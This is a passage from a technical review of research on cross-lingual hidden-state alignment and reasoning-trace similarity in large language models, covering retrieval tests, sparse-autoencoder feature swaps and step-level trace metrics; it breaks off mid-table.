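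Larger models leave the shared region more often. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the hidden states of 50 parallel Belebele questions mostly overlap between layers 18 and 38, although low-resource languages such as Yoruba stay separate. In the 27-billion-parameter version, the states overlap only partly, between layers 14 and 26, and then form tighter clusters by language. The 3-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 differ similarly. These results come from two-dimensional projections of the states, and translations can still match when languages form separate clusters.

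The larger models are still better at retrieving knowledge across languages, so separation does not have to mean poor performance. A larger model can store more facts in each language and has less need to rely on a shared representation. Adding a vector that pushes hidden states towards English raises both accuracy and agreement with English in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, but it helps larger models less. On two of three benchmarks, greater agreement with English appeared to reduce accuracy in the largest Qwen 2.5 model tested.

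Agreement between languages is hard to interpret unless accuracy is held constant. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) notes that a perfectly accurate model must also be consistent. A model that is 90 percent accurate in each of two languages must give the same correct answer to at least 80 percent of the questions, and at 60 percent accuracy the minimum is 20 percent. The paper therefore compares methods separately for pairs of answers that are both correct, both wrong, or one correct and one wrong. When a question has only one correct answer, two correct answers always agree and a correct and a wrong answer never do, so any agreement beyond what accuracy requires must be among the pairs of wrong answers.

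### Reading the question, then finding the answer

A question can match its English version well in the middle layers and still get a wrong answer if something goes wrong later. *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies a task that helps separate these stages. The model reads an English passage and a question in another language, and has to copy the answer from the passage. The answer should be in English whatever the language of the question, so the final hidden states don't need to differ between languages.

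They hypothesize that the model first encodes the question into a form shared between languages, then uses it to find the answer in the passage. To test this, they estimated how much each token contributed to the output at each layer, and recorded the depth by which the token had made 95 percent of its contribution. Question tokens reached this point earlier than passage tokens in all 12 languages. This gap was more stable for questions the model answered reasonably well in every language than for those it answered much better in English than in other languages.

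The hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct followed a similar order. Gao and colleagues divided the average cosine similarity between parallel runs by the average cosine similarity between different questions in the same non-English language. This ratio peaked about a third of the way through the network for the question tokens, and levelled off about halfway through for the last token before the answer.

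In the base version, the ratio for this last token fell steeply in the final few layers. Further training after pre-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, reduced the fall and greatly improved answers to non-English questions. The table gives F1 scores, which here measure the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer:

| Llama 3.1 model | English question | Other languages, average |
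|---|---|---|
| 8B, base | 76.0 | 49.0 |
| 8B, official Instruct version | 77.9 | 72.1 |
| 8B, tuned by Gao and colleagues | 78.8 | 70.8 |
| 70B, base | 82.4 | 58.7 |
| 70B, official Instruct version | 83.3 | 73.1 |

English scores barely changed with this training, while scores in the other languages rose by 14 to 23 points. The base models already had the question-encoding phase, so Gao and colleagues place the bottleneck in the last layers, where the model retrieves and outputs the answer. In the 70B model, similarity still fell sharply at the end even after instruction training, which they suggest is one reason for its larger gap between English and the other languages.

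Part of the fall for the 70B base model may have occurred because it often answered in the language of the question instead of English, which could make its final states differ. This explanation doesn't apply to the 8B base model, which almost never made this mistake.

A more serious problem with treating the fall as the cause of errors is that Gao and colleagues measured these similarities on questions the model answered reasonably well in every language, so a steep fall is compatible with a good answer. The evidence that the fall matters comes from comparing models before and after training, which also changed many other things.

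The patching results also don't fit a bottleneck that is always in the last layers. When an English state inserted at layer 14 corrects an Italian answer, the remaining 18 layers of the Italian run turn that state into the right output, so the problem for those questions arose earlier. However, the passage, question and options in Belebele are all in Italian, while Gao and colleagues gave the model the passage in English. The Belebele task therefore has more non-English text to process, and the failure may well occur at a different depth in each task.

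## Measuring alignment after reasoning begins

The retrieval test for questions needs adjusting for reasoning traces, because traces are not parallel texts. A question and its translation have the same content by design, but the traces a model generates for them can differ in language, length, content and the order of their steps, and any of these differences could lower the score. For example, halfway through the two valid traces for the mango question, the model has reached six in English but eight in Swahili, where it adds one bag at a time. The hidden states should differ at that point even if the model interpreted both questions correctly.

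Reasoning traces also differ in length across languages, which makes them hard to compare sentence by sentence. Liu and colleagues counted the sentences in the traces of a 14-billion-parameter model. On MGSM, the median was 10 sentences in English and 18 in Swahili, so the tenth sentence can be the end of an English trace but the middle of a Swahili one. On the much harder AIME problems, the English traces were longer, with a median of 169 sentences compared with 66 in Swahili.

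The choice of tokens also matters more when a trace follows the question than it does for the question alone. Information flows only forwards through the text, so a trace can't change the hidden states of the question before it. Averaging over the question's tokens therefore gives exactly the same score with or without a trace. Averaging over the whole sequence mixes the unchanged question with the new text. To measure how reasoning affects the match, researchers have to take the vector from the trace or from a token after it.

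The researcher then has to decide which positions to compare. Liu and colleagues compare states at the same fraction of each trace. Bogdanov and Huang count back up to 500 tokens from the last reasoning token, because they expect traces to be most comparable near the answer. Neither method guarantees that the two runs are at the same step. He, Park and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem when they matched steps by relative position in *Soft Token Alignment for Cross-Lingual Reasoning*. They point out that equivalent reasoning may take a different number of steps in another language.

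Comparing states across languages at the start of the answer avoids the matching problem, but the comparison could show high similarity and still reveal almost nothing about the reasoning. *Right Makes Might* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen3-4B attempted each of 1,000 mathematics problems ten times. At the token just before the answer box, the last-layer states of two solutions were more similar when both were correct than when at least one was wrong. At the start of the answer, nearly all pairs had a cosine similarity close to 1, whether the solutions were right or wrong.

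### A design that separates the causes

Six measurements on the same model and the same parallel questions would separate most of these causes:

- **Question only.** The model reads each question and nothing else.
- **Opening marker.** The marker that opens the reasoning trace follows each question, and the vector is the hidden state at that marker.
- **Own traces.** The model writes a trace in the language of each question.
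- **Translated trace.** The researcher takes one trace, for instance the English one, and gives the model its Swahili translation after the Swahili question.
- **English trace.** The same English trace follows both questions, word for word.
- **Same-language control.** The model writes two separate traces for the English question, and the researcher compares those.

Here is an invented set of results for Swahili and English:

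| Measurement | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question only | 82% |
| Opening marker | 80% |
| English trace | 99% |
| Translated trace | 90% |
| Own traces | 65% |
| Same-language control | 70% |

Accuracy falls from 82 percent with the question alone to 65 percent with the model's own traces. The other rows suggest that most of this loss comes from variation between traces that would also occur within one language. Accuracy is 90 percent when the traces contain the same steps in different languages, while two English traces for the same question match only 70 percent of the time. Without these comparisons, the loss could be mistaken for evidence that the two languages drift apart during reasoning.

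The 99 percent for the English trace is weak evidence of cross-lingual alignment because both runs contain the same long text, including its numbers. This makes the right match easy to find even if the Swahili question had no effect. A researcher can check this by putting the English trace after an unrelated Swahili question. If the states stay just as similar, the match comes from the trace. Still, the comparison is useful because the tokens of the two traces correspond exactly, so it doesn't require pooling or guessing which steps belong together.

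A translated trace also contains the numbers and often the answer, so retrieval may improve because there is more text to match. Cutting every trace before it first mentions the answer removes part of this help. The candidates should also include traces for near-copies of the question. The model might never write the translated trace itself in Swahili, in which case its hidden states on that trace show how it reads such reasoning rather than how it reasons.

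### What researchers have measured

No known study measures retrieval on the same questions both with and without a reasoning trace. The contrast comes from separate studies that use different models, tokens and measures, so the difference between their scores is meaningless.

Studies commonly measure alignment on questions alone, as *LinguaMap* does. One study measures it at the marker that opens the reasoning, and two measure it on reasoning traces that the model generated itself. For translated traces or a shared English trace, existing studies examine models' answers rather than their hidden states.

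Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, swapped reasoning traces between languages to test how consistent the traces were. They also cut traces short and inserted errors, and found that models relied on their traces to varying degrees. This affects any measurement on a fixed trace, because a model that largely ignores the trace could still answer correctly.

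*Beyond Input Understanding* (2026) varies the input language and the reasoning language separately. When the questions were in English and the reasoning traces were in low-resource languages, Qwen3-4B solved 62.4 percent of easy problems but only 2.0 percent of medium ones. With English traces, it solved 53.6 percent of the medium problems. The questions were in English both times, so a failure to understand a foreign question can't explain the difference. A study of the model's own traces in each language would mix the effect of the reasoning language with that of the input language.

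*Right Makes Might* offers a method for obtaining part of the same-language control, using ten solutions per problem, but its test includes no second language for comparison.

He and colleagues report figures that could easily pass for a measurement with traces. They computed the average cosine similarity between parallel MGSM problems in seven languages, using 50 problems per language:

| Model | Layer 1 | Middle layer | Last layer |
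|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.24 |

He et al. label these figures "discrete thinking", but the model wrote no reasoning. Each sequence contains only the question and the correct final answer, and the vector is the average of all its tokens, most of which belong to the question. The figures therefore resemble a question-only measurement, and like retrieval curves for questions, they fall in the layers near the output. They are raw cosine similarities, so part of the near-perfect match in the middle layers may come from hidden states that all point in similar directions.

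How far the figure falls by the last layer also depends on the problems. For Qwen3-8B, it fell to 0.23 on MGSM but only to 0.45 on the 2024 AIME problems. This may be because competition problems contain more formulas, which look the same in every language.

### The state just before reasoning

The English–Korean measurement at the opening marker comes from *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis*, which compares several ways of training a model with 3 billion parameters, SmolLM3-3B. The researchers made multiple-choice questions from English texts on cybersecurity by hiding part of a passage and asking which option fills the gap. They then trained versions of the model by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct choices:

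- One version saw the questions in English only.
- Another saw them in Korean only.
- A bilingual version saw English and Korean questions as separate examples.
- The code-switched version also saw questions that mixed the languages. In some, the passage was in one language and the options in the other. In others, translations replaced some phrases within the passage.

The researchers then gave the models 500 parallel questions and compared the states at the marker, using mean-centred cosine and average neuron-wise correlation. The match rose in the middle layers of every version. From layers 12 to 24 of 36, the code-switched version had the best match on both measures. The bilingual version matched less well, so having both languages in separate examples did not produce the same effect. The paper plots these results as curves without stating the values.

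Centring makes this comparison more convincing because it removes any constant difference that arises when a model starts its traces in the language of the question, Korean or English.

The code-switched version also answered better. Its average accuracy on three Korean cybersecurity tests was 61.5 percent, compared with 58.5 percent after Korean-only training and 55.8 percent after bilingual training. On the test that supplied the 500 questions, the share of questions that each version answered correctly in both languages rose as well:

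| Version | Correct in both languages | Expected if the two results were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.4% | 28.7% |
| English only | 62.0% | 55.6% |
| Bilingual | 64.0% | 58.1% |
| Code-switched | 74.4% | 68.3% |

The last column multiplies each version's English accuracy by its Korean accuracy. All three trained versions exceed this product by about 6 points, so higher accuracy alone would produce about the same improvement from bilingual to code-switched training. Code-switched training improved both the internal match and the answers, but these figures don't show that it increased agreement between the two languages beyond the effect of higher accuracy.

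Because the measurement stops at the marker, it can't show whether the better match lasts once the model starts to write.

### Similarity during the trace

Liu and colleagues measured alignment within the reasoning trace. They used three sizes of a DeepSeek-R1 model, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its larger reasoning model. The problems came from MGSM and AIME, in eleven languages grouped by resource level: high (English, Spanish, German, French, Russian and Chinese), middle (Bengali, Japanese and Thai) and low (Swahili and Telugu).

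The researchers cut each MGSM trace at every tenth of its length and each AIME trace at every twentieth, then compared the hidden state at the end of each shortened trace with its English counterpart. They averaged the cosine similarities over layers to track changes along the trace, and over cuts to track changes with layer depth.

Representations of high-resource languages were more similar to those of English than representations of other languages were, and Liu and colleagues describe this pattern as stable across layers and reasoning steps. They do not report that similarity falls as the trace grows, so their results don't support the idea that languages start with similar representations that diverge during reasoning.

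Writing systems don't explain the gap. Chinese and Russian were close to English despite their different scripts, while Swahili, which uses the Latin alphabet, was not. Liu and colleagues note that how closely the languages are related may contribute. Swahili states may also all lie somewhat apart from English ones, whatever the problem. A retrieval test could check this, but the study reports only raw cosines, as plots.

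Solved problems were clearly closer to English than unsolved ones only in the middle group. In high-resource languages, however, a modest gap appeared later in the trace, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the model was by then settling on a wrong answer. Swahili states were far from English whether or not the problem was solved, and were more similar to states in other languages.

For high-resource languages, the comparison probably includes few unsolved problems, because strong models seldom fail a grade-school problem in all ten attempts. The small gap in these languages is therefore weaker evidence than a similar gap on harder problems would be.

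### How much the model knows at each cut

The two runs may also know different amounts at the same fraction of the trace. To measure this, Liu and colleagues closed each shortened trace and made the model answer at once. Let a(r) be the share of problems it solves when it sees a fraction r of its trace. Among the solved problems, let g(r) be the share in which the correct answer already appears in the visible part. Their latent reasoning score is

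LRS = ∫ a(r) × (1 − g(r)) dr, from r = 0 to r = 1

This score counts correct answers that the model can produce before writing them down. Suppose a model solves 20 percent of problems with no reasoning trace, 60 percent with half of it and 90 percent with all of it. Among the solved problems, the answer is visible in the trace for none at the start, 20 percent halfway and all at the end. Multiplying accuracy by the share of solved problems whose answer is not yet visible gives 0.20, 0.48 and 0. Joining these points with straight lines and taking the area underneath gives a score of 0.29. The area under the accuracy curve a(r) alone, which ignores whether the answer is visible, would be 0.575.

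For the 32-billion-parameter model on MGSM, the results included:

| Language | Area under a(r) | Latent reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Chinese | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Thai | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Swahili | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Telugu | 0.39 | 0.30 |

At a given cut, the model is thus more likely to answer correctly in English than in Swahili. This delay may explain part of the lower similarity in Swahili. A fairer comparison would use only cuts at which the model can answer correctly in both languages, or in neither.

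On AIME, the same model's latent reasoning score was 0.06 in English and 0.04 or less in every other language. The model rarely had the answer before writing it down, so these problems are better suited to studying how the states change during reasoning. However, having few correct answers in low-resource languages would make it hard to split the results by correctness.

The training method also affects what a late cut in the trace measures. Nemotron-32B, a reasoning model trained further by reinforcement learning, often wrote the correct answer within the first fifth of its trace and then kept checking it. Its English score on MGSM was only 0.11, because the answer was usually already visible by the time the model could give it. Its hidden states from most of the trace could therefore match between languages because both traces already contain the same answer. Liu and colleagues compared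 hidden states between languages only in the DeepSeek models.

Memorised answers could also raise similarity, although writing a trace makes them less common. On English questions with one number changed, the 32-billion-parameter model gave the original answer 32 percent of the time without a trace and 20 percent of the time when it wrote a new trace. Both figures overstate memorisation, because the original answer was still correct for about one in ten edited questions.

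Liu and colleagues also used the logit lens to track how highly each layer ranked the first token of the correct answer. The curves were very similar in all eleven languages, and they conclude that reasoning follows an English-centred path that the languages largely share. The curves are evidence that the answer rises in rank at similar layers in each language, but not that the shared path is centred on English. The answer is the same number in every language, and any path that produces that number must raise its rank at some layer.

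### Swapping features between languages

If two hidden states are similar because they serve the same function, swapping parts of them should not change what the model does next. Bogdanov and Huang tested this in five models with up to 4 billion parameters, using MGSM problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. Each model generated its own reasoning trace in every language. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved in all six languages, which left between 60 and 202, and replayed the traces to record the hidden states.

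They first computed CKA, which compares the pattern of similarities among problems in two languages, at the last token before the answer. In Phi-3-mini, CKA peaked at about 31 percent of the network's depth. In the other four models it peaked between 88 and 100 percent, whereas retrieval on questions usually peaks in the middle. The difference fits the explanation that states separate near the output because the model has to predict words in different languages. Here the model was about to write an answer block in the same format whatever the language, which would make the last layers differ less. But the measures and models also differ, so the reasoning trace may not have moved the peak.

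To exchange parts of a state, Bogdanov and Huang trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a hidden state x as a short list of active features:

f = ReLU(TopK(W₁x + b₁)), and x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Each autoencoder has between 8,192 and 12,288 features. TopK keeps the 128 largest values and ReLU sets any negative ones to zero, so at most 128 features are active. The last step uses these to compute x̂, an approximation of the original state.

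To transfer features from a German trace to an English trace for the same problem, the procedure is:

1. Compute the active features of both states.
2. Find the features that are active in both.
3. Replace the English values of these features with the German ones and leave the other features alone.
4. Rebuild the state, adding back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reproduce in the English original.
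5. Continue the English run with the new state and record how much the probabilities of the next token change at the end of the reasoning.

The change in step 5 is a KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. A swap of many features naturally has more effect than a swap of a few, so Bogdanov and Huang divide by the number of shared features:

disruption per feature = (KL between languages − KL within one language) / number of shared features

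They also trained a second autoencoder for each layer. It had to rebuild the state too, but training additionally pushed it to give similar features to all traces of the same problem, in any language and at any position. Neither autoencoder changes the language model. They are two ways of describing the same hidden states. The second one raised CKA at nearly every layer, which made it possible to test whether a description that looks more similar across languages also contains features that are easier to exchange:

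| Model | Active features shared between languages, first autoencoder | Average gain in CKA, second autoencoder | Layers with less disruption per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6% | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96% | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |

Llama had the largest gain in CKA, yet disruption per feature fell at fewer than half of its layers and doubled at layer 19. In Gemma, CKA rose at every layer, but the features also became harder to exchange at every layer. These results are the basis for Bogdanov and Huang's earlier warning about relying on CKA.

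Swapping the values of shared features between two languages often changed the model's behaviour, even when the languages shared most of their features. At layer 15 of Gemma, 96.5 percent of the active features were shared, and the swap changed the most probable next token in 63 percent of cases. At layer 11 of Llama, only 5.7 percent were shared, and the token changed in 9 percent of cases. The Llama rate was lower because the swap replaced much less of each state, not because the states were more alike. Two languages can use the same features at quite different strengths, and a count of shared features does not measure that difference.

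Dividing by the number of features can hide an increase in how often the model's predictions change. At layer 17 of Qwen3-1.7B, the second autoencoder reduced disruption per feature but more than doubled the number of features exchanged. The most probable next token changed in 30.0 percent of cases, up from 25.8 percent. The table lists that layer as an improvement, although a user of the model would notice more changes. These figures don't measure how often the final answer would change, because the researchers did not let the model continue writing.

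Two controls test whether the exchanged values contain anything specific to the problem. One takes the values from a different problem, and the other shuffles them among the shared features. Swaps between languages on the same problem were less disruptive than the controls in 25 of 28 comparisons. In one exception, Gemma, values from another problem did about as little damage as values from the same one. Many of Gemma's shared features may therefore occur in almost any mathematical trace, in which case they are not evidence of the same reasoning.

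The most widely shared features support this reading. Many respond to punctuation at the end of a sentence or to the phrase that introduces the answer, and the strongest are concentrated where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. Comparing states at the ends of sentences, as Liu and colleagues do, can therefore mislead, because two states may be similar only in that both mark the end of a step, even if one step gives six and the other gives eight.

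The study can't show how much of the disruption comes from language, because each model wrote one trace per problem in each language. Without a second English trace, there was no way to test what happens when one English solution is swapped for another. The test set was also small for some models. Bogdanov and Huang reserved 15 percent of the problems for it, which left nine for Llama. The swaps used only problems solved in six high-resource languages, so they leave out wrong answers and languages such as Swahili, where Liu and colleagues found a weaker match with English.

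## Comparing the written reasoning traces

Researchers who compare traces as text can compare every step of one trace with every step of the other, so they don't have to decide which token positions correspond. This also works for closed models. Sun and colleagues give each pair of traces three scores: structural similarity (S) for the content of the steps, order consistency (τ) for their order, and whole-response similarity (H) as a simple baseline.

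### How the three scores work

The prompt tells the model to number its steps with the same English header, "Step 1:" and so on, whatever the language of the reasoning. The models' built-in reasoning modes are off, so the traces are short, orderly explanations, unlike the long traces that reasoning models write on hard problems. The method then has six steps:

1. Cut each trace into steps at the headers, and each step into sentences. Leave out the line with the final answer.
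2. Turn every sentence into a vector with LaBSE, a separate multilingual sentence encoder. Compute the cosine similarity c of each sentence in one trace with each sentence in the other.
3. Calibrate the cosines for the language pair. The floor is the average cosine between sentences from traces of different questions. The ceiling is the 90th percentile of the cosines between sentences and their machine translations. The calibrated similarity is

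   c′ = (c − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

   with negative results set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1.
4. Compare every step of one trace with every step of the other. For each sentence in the first step, find the highest c′ in the second step, and average these values to get p. Do the same from the second step to get r. The similarity of the two steps is 2pr / (p + r).
5. Apply the same formula one level up. Average the best match of each step in the first trace, do the same for the second trace, and combine the two averages. The result is S.
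6. For H, turn each whole trace into one vector with BGE-M3, an encoder that accepts long texts, and take the cosine similarity of the two vectors.

The floors differ between language pairs, ranging from 0.16 to 0.38 on one benchmark. Calibration almost never changes which traces rank as most similar within a language pair.

Order consistency uses the step similarities from the fourth step. For each step in trace a, Sun and colleagues cube its similarities to the steps in trace b and divide by their sum, which turns them into matching probabilities that favour the strongest match. For any two steps in a, their matches in b can then be in the same order, in the opposite order, or on the same step. The score in one direction is

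τ(a → b) = the average, over all pairs of steps in a, of P(same order) − P(opposite order)

and τ is the mean of the two directions. It runs from −1 for reversed order to 1 for identical order.

### A pair of traces worked by hand

The two valid mango traces from earlier have three steps each:

| Step | English trace | Swahili trace, translated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two bags of three mangoes make six. | Asha has five mangoes. |
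| 2 | Asha already had five mangoes. | The first bag brings her to eight. |
| 3 | Five and six make eleven. | The second bag brings her to eleven. |

Suppose the floor is 0.25 and the ceiling is 0.95. If English step 2 and Swahili step 1 have a cosine of 0.88, their calibrated similarity is 0.63/0.70, or 0.9. The other values in this table are also invented:

| | Swahili 1 | Swahili 2 | Swahili 3 |
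|---|---|---|---|
| English 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| English 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| English 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Each step has only one sentence, so these are also the step similarities. If English step 2 had a second sentence with no counterpart, p would be 0.45 and r would be 0.9, and the similarity would fall to 0.6.

The best matches for the English steps score 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6, which average 0.63. The best matches for the Swahili steps score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6, which have the same average, so S is 0.63.

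The calculation of τ starts from the English trace. Step 1 matches Swahili steps 2 and 3 with equal probability, step 2 matches Swahili step 1, and step 3 matches Swahili step 3. English steps 1 and 2 score −1 because their matches are in the opposite order. Steps 1 and 3 score 0.5 because their matches are in the same order as the English steps half the time and are the same Swahili step otherwise. Steps 2 and 3 score 1 because their matches are in the same order. τ is the average of the three scores, 0.17.

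From the Swahili side, only step 3 has two possible matches, with similarities of 0.4 and 0.6. Their cubes are 0.064 and 0.216, which give probabilities of 23 and 77 percent. The three pairs of steps score −1, 0.54 and 0.77, an average of 0.10. Averaging the two directions gives a τ of 0.14. Both traces are correct, but they share only part of their content, and the order of their steps agrees much less.

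Sun and colleagues checked the scores by altering one trace deliberately. They compared an English trace about whether Aristotle could have used a laptop with several Chinese versions:

| Chinese version | H | S | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translation | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Same steps in reverse order | 0.83 | 0.86 | −0.96 |
| One step missing | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| General historical claims in place of the dates | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
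| Reasoning about an unrelated subject | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

Removing a step or reversing the order of the steps barely changes H. The unrelated trace still has a τ of 0.50, so τ means little when S is very low. Even a direct translation scores only 0.83 on S, so 0.83 is a more realistic upper reference point than 1.

### Correct answers with different traces

The main test covers six models: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, gpt-oss-120b and two sizes of Qwen3. They answered questions in Arabic, English, Spanish, Hindi, Russian, Vietnamese and Chinese, which make 21 language pairs. The questions came from MMLU-ProX, SciBench (university-level science calculations) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require everyday knowledge).

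Sun and colleagues compared two traces only if both answers were correct. A language model also checked the traces behind the correct answers, and they dropped a question if it judged any of them invalid. The remaining differences should therefore mostly be differences between acceptable explanations. Averaged over the six models, the scores were:

| Benchmark | H | S | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-ProX | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
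| SciBench | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| StrategyQA | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

Across the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, H ranged from 0.770 to 0.857, S from 0.502 to 0.629 and τ from 0.307 to 0.470.

H and S use different encoders and only S is calibrated, so the gap between them isn't meaningful in itself. Sun and colleagues instead ranked the trace pairs within each language pair on both scores. Depending on the language pair, between 52.1 and 67.3 percent of the trace pairs in the top quarter on H were outside the top quarter on S. If H and S were unrelated, this share would be 75 percent, so H contains some information about the steps, but too little to replace a comparison of them.

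The share was still 50.1 to 60.9 percent when Sun and colleagues used BGE-M3 for both scores on the three Claude Opus 4.6 evaluations, so this mismatch doesn't come from the choice of encoders. It was 49.5 to 71.0 percent among traces with equal numbers of steps, so the mismatch doesn't come only from differences in step count.

The last step matched worst, although the same answer came next in both traces. On average, its best match scored 0.042 lower than those of the middle steps. Short steps tend to match less well, which explains part of the difference on two of the three benchmarks.

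### Two English traces also differ

As a same-language control, Sun and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 reword English questions, reusing as little of the original wording as possible while keeping every number and the exact meaning. They gave both versions to gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.2 and compared the two English traces. For the same questions, they also compared the original English trace with the traces in the other six languages.

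The two English traces agreed more closely, with S higher by an average of 0.090 over 337 questions (95 percent confidence interval 0.077 to 0.103). The difference was positive for 272 of the questions, and its average in each of the six combinations of model and benchmark ranged from 0.041 to 0.136. Order consistency was also higher within English in all six. Calibration slightly favoured the English pairs in most combinations, but after correcting for this, the difference in S was still at least 0.046.

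Changing the language therefore adds to the divergence, but much of it also occurs between two English traces. Averaged over the six combinations, S was 0.63 between two English traces and 0.54 between an English trace and one in another language. These averages are 0.37 and 0.46 below the maximum of 1, so about four fifths of the cross-language shortfall would remain without any change of language.

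The mismatch between H and S also appears within English. Of the English pairs in the top quarter on H, 41.2 to 60.0 percent were outside the top quarter on S, compared with 50.5 to 64.6 percent of the cross-language pairs in the same test. H is therefore a poor measure of whether the steps agree in either setting, and the mismatch is not evidence of a problem with multilingual reasoning.

The control has one paraphrase per question and covers two of the six models. Sun and colleagues did not run the same English question several times with random sampling, so they can't separate the effect of new wording from ordinary variation between runs. Translation may also have made some questions slightly harder or less clear, which a good paraphrase would not do, and the comparison would then include that difference in the effect of language.

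### What human readers noticed

Bilingual volunteers read 60 pairs of traces in English and Chinese, and other volunteers read 60 in English and Spanish. All the traces came from Claude Opus 4.6, and both answers were always correct. The volunteers rated the reasoning as the same, partially different or substantially different, without seeing any scores. The rank correlations with their ratings were:

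| Score | English–Chinese | English–Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| τ | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| H | −0.07 | 0.03 |

Sun and colleagues chose pairs that covered the full range of both H and S, so a narrow range doesn't explain H's failure. S predicted the ratings significantly better than H in both studies. For traces with a low S, the volunteers mainly reported missing content, a different division into steps or a different order, and rarely a difference in wording alone.

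Still, these correlations are moderate, and the volunteers often disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.41 for the Chinese study and 0.58 for the Spanish one. The ratings cover only 120 pairs from one model. They are evidence that S measures something readers notice, but they don't show how well S would work for other models or for a language like Swahili.

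OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did no better as a judge. On the English–Chinese pairs, its ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.24, and it never rated two traces as substantially different.

### Whether resembling English helps

Some researchers treat similarity to English as a goal. *Think Natively* (2025), for example, describes a training reward for reasoning that matches the English trace for the same question. In *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2026) examined whether this similarity is associated with correct answers. They tested four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters in ten languages, including Swahili, on two problem sets, a corrected version of MGSM and the multilingual AIME.

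The comparison covers 16 features of each question and trace. Three concern the match with English, including the quality of the question's translation. Five describe the reasoning steps, such as how many there are and whether each follows from the steps it depends on. Each of the other eight is the share of steps with a particular role, such as planning, calculating or self-checking. OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned the roles and marked which steps depended on which.

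For each feature and language, Ki and colleagues estimated the probability of a correct answer as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βz))

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the feature is above its average in that language. They report how much this probability changes between z = −1 and z = 1. If α is 0 and β is 0.5, it rises from 38 to 62 percent, so the effect is 24 points.

Unlike S, their "structural similarity" compares only the roles of the steps. Suppose the English roles are setup, plan, calculation and answer, and the Swahili roles are setup, calculation and answer. Each matching role adds 2 points and the missing plan subtracts 1, for a total of 5. The maximum for the shorter trace is 6, so the similarity is 5/6, or 0.83, even if the two calculations have nothing in common.

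Traces that resembled English ones, in meaning or in the roles of their steps, were more often correct. The number of steps had almost no effect. Traces with more expressions of confusion or changes of plan usually had wrong answers. Some effects differed between languages. On the MGSM problems, more self-checking went with correct answers in English but with wrong ones in Swahili and Telugu.

In one problem about DVD sales, three customers buy one DVD each, two buy two each and three buy none, so the answer is 7 DVDs. In the English trace, the model checks that the groups add up to eight customers and moves on. In the Swahili trace, it keeps reopening steps it has already settled and ends with 10. The self-checking may therefore be a sign that the model is struggling rather than the cause of the error.

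Ki and colleagues then tested whether the features could help pick a good trace. Each model wrote 32 traces per question, and the researchers kept the one with the highest value on a given feature. The accuracy of the chosen traces on AIME was:

| Model | Random choice | Similar meaning to English | Similar step roles to English | Direct utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 18.3% | 20.0% | 20.4% | 24.6% |
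| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 24.4% | 29.7% | 29.7% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.7% | 42.2% | 48.0% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8% | 46.9% | 47.7% | 51.2% |

Direct utility is the share of steps on which the final answer depends, either immediately or through other steps. Choosing traces by direct utility doesn't require an English trace, and it worked better for every model than choosing by similarity to English. Its gains over random choice were statistically significant, but the gains from similarity to English were not. On the easier MGSM problems, choosing by similar meaning raised the smallest model's accuracy from 36.9 to 43.0 percent but didn't consistently help the other models.

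Resemblance to the English trace thus seems to be a useful but replaceable signal. Part of its usefulness may come from the answer itself, since the English trace is more often correct and a trace that reaches the same number will tend to look more like it. The AIME comparison may also underrate similarity of meaning. Ki and colleagues measured it with LaBSE, which Sun and colleagues rejected for whole traces because it processes only 256 tokens. AIME traces averaged 275 steps, so unless Ki and colleagues split the traces first, the score reflects little more than the opening.

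The selection test used the same questions as the search for useful features, and AIME has only 60 of them. The gains could be smaller on new problems.

### Whether a trace supports its own answer

A trace can look much like its English counterpart and still fail to justify its conclusion. *Beg to Differ* tests for this in about 65,000 traces from six Llama and Qwen models answering history, politics and general-knowledge questions in six languages. The researchers translated each trace into English, removed its final answer, and gave it to another model, Llama 4 Scout, with the question and the options. Llama 4 Scout then inferred which option the reasoning supported. The researchers counted a trace as inconsistent if the inferred option differed from the original model's answer or if Llama 4 Scout found no clear conclusion.

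Averaging the published rates over the six models gives:

| Language | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
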